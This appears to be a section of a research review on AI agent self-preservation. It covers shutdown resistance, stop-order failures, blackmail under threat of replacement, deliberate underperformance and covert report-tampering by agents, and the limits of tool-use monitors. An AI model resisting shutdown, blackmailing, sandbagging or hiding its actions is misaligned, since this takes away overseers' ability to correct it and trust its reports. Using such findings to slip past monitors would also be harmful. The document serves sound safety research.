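### What makes self-preservation more likely

To look for causes, Zhang and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios in which eight pressures all favored self-preservation, then lowered one pressure at a time. With all eight high, self-preservation blocked the required outcome in 24% of episodes. The last column shows how many percentage points that rate fell when they lowered each pressure:

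| Pressure | High | Lowered | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes for the agent | Permanent deletion | A restricted mode | 12 |
| Risk to the work | The backup will probably fail | The work continues without the agent | 8 |
| Default | Nothing happens unless the agent acts | The step happens unless the agent blocks it | 8 |
| Autonomy | The agent gets only a goal | The person asks for each check in turn | 7 |
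| Person's attitude to harm | Accepts it | Puts the people at risk first | 7 |
| Realism | Plain description | Exaggerated disaster | 6 |
| Agent's value | Nothing else comes close | A better successor is ready | 5 (not significant) |
| Oversight | Nobody sees what the agent did | An outside reviewer gets the full log | 4 (not significant) |

How often agents showed self-preservation also varied with the kind of decision. They did so most often, in 69% of episodes, when they had to give up access or computing power. Decisions about reporting their own faults ranked second, and decisions about accepting shutdown ranked near the middle.

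When the agent faced restriction instead of deletion, cases in which it cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3% of all episodes, but cases in which it cited its task stayed at 12%. A reliable backup roughly halved the cases in which the agent cited its task and did not change the number in which it cited its own fate.

The reasons agents give can be misleading, so Zhang and colleagues also compared scenarios that asked for the same decision but changed who would be harmed. On a short knowledge test, agents deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences. But agents also protected things other than themselves. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, and in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In a round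 of cost cuts, agents broke the rules to save themselves in 51% of episodes and to save an ordinary tool in 64%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The agents' own survival therefore affects what they do, but it accounts for only part of the 26.4%. The controlled scenarios all share one plot, and one small model plays every person and writes every tool result, so the pressures may have different effects in other settings.

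### Direct orders to stop

An agent has less to decide when a stop request arrives in the middle of a job. Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on such requests in 63,000 trials, and the models could verify who had sent each request. The agents failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on one set of software tasks, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in replays of real developers' sessions. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 each failed to stop in at most 0.3% of trials in all three settings.

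These rates are far below those in *SURVIVAL*. The models and scoring differ, and so does the situation tested, since a verified order leaves an agent less room to argue for staying on than a decision delegated to it. An agent may stop reliably when ordered to and still avoid shutdown when it is allowed to decide.

When Biyani and colleagues removed the agent's means of verifying a shutdown request, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning that the agent kept working without refusing or asking for a delay. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures happened even though the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine.

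One request was to stop because the agent had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it may process. Without verification, this request produced the most failures, 21% on the software tasks and 31% on the command-line tasks. Although the message was an order to stop, Kimi K3 took it as a reason to apply its fix before the budget ran out, which would have been a sensible response to a budget warning alone.

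The experiment covers only what an agent does after it receives a request. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never making a request would score as fully compliant. It would pass the second of the five tests but fail the third.

### Shutdown partway through a task

In an earlier experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a chance to interfere with the shutdown itself. The models took the math test that Rajamanoharan and Nanda later examined, in which asking for the next problem partway through triggers a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

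Those runs contained no instruction to allow shutdown. Adding one to the user's prompt reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt clarified that the instruction applied even if shutdown interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when the prompt stated that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

In their reanalysis, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used their own version of the task and a stricter measure that counted even saving work before the shutdown as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of runs without an instruction to allow shutdown and in 84% with one. It complied in all 1,000 runs when the prompt made the order of priorities clear, and again in every run when the prompt added that a newer model would replace it and its own copy would be wiped. With the original instructions, it also complied in all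 1,000 runs if the shutdown came after it had finished the problems.

That last result is strong evidence against a general wish to keep running, at least in this setting. If Gemini had valued its survival for its own sake, finishing the problems should have made little difference. Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the resistance under clearer instructions came from one model. However, Zhang and colleagues note that telling models they would never run again modestly increased sabotage in those that already resisted. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, describes a later Palisade test with a robot, in which instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

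### Threats of replacement

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In one test, the model played an office assistant that learned from emails that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The prompt encouraged the model to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. Notebookcheck reports that the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

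Lynch and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of test to 16 models from several developers. According to Chin, most of the models resorted to blackmail, leaking secrets or something similar when the researchers removed the less harmful options.

This design makes the motive hard to identify. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that harmful action was the model's only way to preserve its goal, so the model may have been solving the problem it was given. Some models also argued that their removal would be bad for the company. The models' beliefs about the test mattered too. Zhang and colleagues recount that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% when it said it was a test.

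Later Claude models score at or near zero on the original blackmail test, according to Chin. That is progress, but newer models are also better at recognizing tests. Anthropic reports that statements about being evaluated appear significantly more often in Claude Sonnet 5's output than in earlier models' output. A low score can reflect better behavior, recognition of the test or both. But recognizing a test doesn't guarantee a low score. In *SURVAIVAL*, Kimi K3's reasoning described 95% of the controlled episodes as probable tests, and the model still showed self-preservation in 29% of those episodes.

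### Agents that have to feed themselves

Unlike these tests, the one in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) required agents to maintain themselves. It put language models in a grid world where moving uses 2 units of energy, standing still uses 1 and finding food adds 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

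In one test, two agents started with 20 units of energy each and no food. Each could share energy or kill the other and take what it had. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83% and never attacked. With an added sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o attacked in 17% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the sentence.

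Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's drop reflects a genuine survival instinct, which the game framing switches off. Role-play explains the drop at least as well. The prompt told the agents that they could die and kill, and asked for their "thoughts and feelings", which can lead a model to write as a character in danger. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition.

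In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of lethal poison. GPT-4o complied in 33% of trials, compared with 100% when the path was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied, but they made only about half as much progress as on the safe path. They may have died before they reached the treasure. If so, the agents that turned back gave up nothing, and their caution is weak evidence of whether they would put survival above a task they could complete.

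Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made thinking itself use energy. Writing T tokens costs a model of size S

0.015 · T · √S

units. For a thousand tokens, a model with 9 billion parameters pays 45 units and one with 4 billion pays 30. The agents earn energy by answering exam questions, and those that run out stay inactive until another agent donates some. The prompt gave all five agents survival as their main motivation. When it also told them to maximize the group's total energy, some donated so much to revive others that they deactivated themselves. When it told them to maximize their own energy, they rarely chose direct sabotage, even when the researchers made it available at low cost.

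Explicitly telling an agent to survive therefore didn't make it put survival above everything else. Deactivation had only minor consequences, however, because a donation could reverse it.

Longer-running worlds show more varied behavior. In *OpenLife* (2026), six agents had to earn the energy that kept them running, and responded to shortages by saving, waiting or changing strategy. In *TerraLingua* (2026), where agents know how much energy and life they have left, one agent took energy from another and described this as self-defense. Conflicts between agents over resources don't show how an agent would respond if its operator told it to stop, and the worlds of Masumori and Ikegami and of Hansen and colleagues contain no such command. Adding one, and varying how much energy the agent has when it receives the command, would directly test whether self-maintenance turns into self-preservation.

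The closest match to the five-level robot is the real one in *Butter-Bench*, where Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) had language models control a small wheeled robot with a charging dock. The researchers let the robot's battery run low, led the model to believe that the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in return for a picture of a confidential document on somebody's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, though it may not have understood that the document was confidential. Repeating the request with a working charger would show whether the battery problem affected its decision.

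On an ordinary delivery in the same study, the robot had to wait for the user to take the butter before it went home to charge. Grok 4 headed for the dock six seconds after announcing its arrival. The models were bad at waiting in general, and only about 10% of their attempts at this task succeeded, so the early departure is weak evidence that Grok 4 was prioritizing its battery.

### Three explanations and how to separate them

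Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies in October 2026 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the behavior. The two studies they reviewed on the subject, one of them by Lynch and colleagues, used artificial crises and prompts that stressed the model's goals. Uuk and colleagues conclude that such evidence can't yet show whether models pursue survival as a means to an end or are responding to the scenario in some simpler way.

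An agent that keeps running against orders may have misunderstood which instruction comes first. It may also be carrying on with its task out of trained persistence, without giving the shutdown much weight. Or it may protect its ability to act because it expects to need it, which is the prediction of instrumental convergence. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Change to the experiment | Unclear instructions | Persistence at the task | Survival as a means |
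|---|---|---|---|
| State clearly that shutdown comes first | Resistance stops | Resistance may continue | Resistance may continue |
| Let the agent finish before shutdown | Resistance stops | Resistance stops | Resistance continues if the agent has later goals |
| Guarantee that another system will do the work | Little change | Little change | Resistance falls |
| Let the agent act before any stop request | No interference | No interference | Interference, if it helps enough |

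Unclear instructions best explain the math experiments, since stating the priorities clearly removed nearly all the resistance. Persistence better explains the agents that verified an order to stop and then kept working. In *SURVAIVAL*, a reliable backup reduced resistance, which suggests that some agents stayed on to make sure the work got done. None of these three explanations covers the agents that cited their own fate and behaved differently when they faced restriction instead of deletion. Those agents may value continuing to exist for its own sake, or they may be playing a character that does.

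A more decisive experiment would let the agent finish its present task, tell it clearly that shutdown takes priority, and then give it an opportunity to make a future shutdown less likely by sacrificing something. In half the runs, the later tasks would depend on the agent, and in the other half another system would do them equally well. An agent that takes the opportunity only when the later tasks depend on it is treating survival as a means to completing them. If it takes the opportunity in both cases, it either values survival itself or behaves as if it did. The agent should have to discover the opportunity while working, whereas the models in the DReST experiments faced written choices about influencing an overseer.

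### What this means for formal specifications

These results neither confirm nor refute the theorems about shutdown, because nobody knows whether the models have preferences stable enough for the theorems to apply. One sentence about a game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17% without changing the rules of its world. An agent with a fixed utility function over outcomes, and fixed beliefs about what its actions do, would not respond that way. A designer therefore can't infer a constraint set or a utility function from a model's behavior in one test and expect it to hold in the next.

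The results suggest that a specification should cover cuts to an agent's access or resources as well as shutdown. Agents resisted losing access or computing power more often than they resisted shutdown, and the five-level robot could have a reason to do the same. If its operator reduces its maximum charge from 4 to 3, it can still keep itself going forever, but it reaches the worksite with charge 2 and has to turn back immediately, so it can never work again. If its secondary goal is work, it has as much reason to resist the smaller battery as to resist being switched off, and a rule that protects only the off button wouldn't prevent that.

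It also matters whether stopping an agent requires its cooperation. In *SURVAIVAL*, 82% of self-preservation cases blocked the outcome when the agent had to carry out the step itself. When the step would happen by default, fewer than half did, although agents objected more often. The robot's button cuts its power directly, which is safer than asking the robot to switch itself off.

A low failure rate does not guarantee that an agent will always stop when asked. If an agent had an independent 0.3% chance of ignoring each stop request, it would have about a 95% chance of ignoring at least one of 1,000 requests. A guaranteed kernel rules out any such chance. A stochastic kernel can allow it, but only with a reliable estimate of its size. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop in 0.9% of trials on software tasks and 11.7% on command-line tasks, so an estimate from one kind of work may be badly wrong for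 another.

A designer could instead apply the viability specification outside the model. The model would propose actions, and a separate controller would carry out only those in the regulation map. The rule would hold regardless of how the prompt was worded, but only for actions whose effects the controller could recognize. In 13% of the self-preservation cases in *SURVAIVAL*, the agent used the expected tool but altered what it submitted, for instance by leaving important information out of a report. When agents had to evaluate themselves or recommend whether they should be kept, 65% of the self-preservation was covert, and checks of tool use alone caught only about a quarter of such cases.
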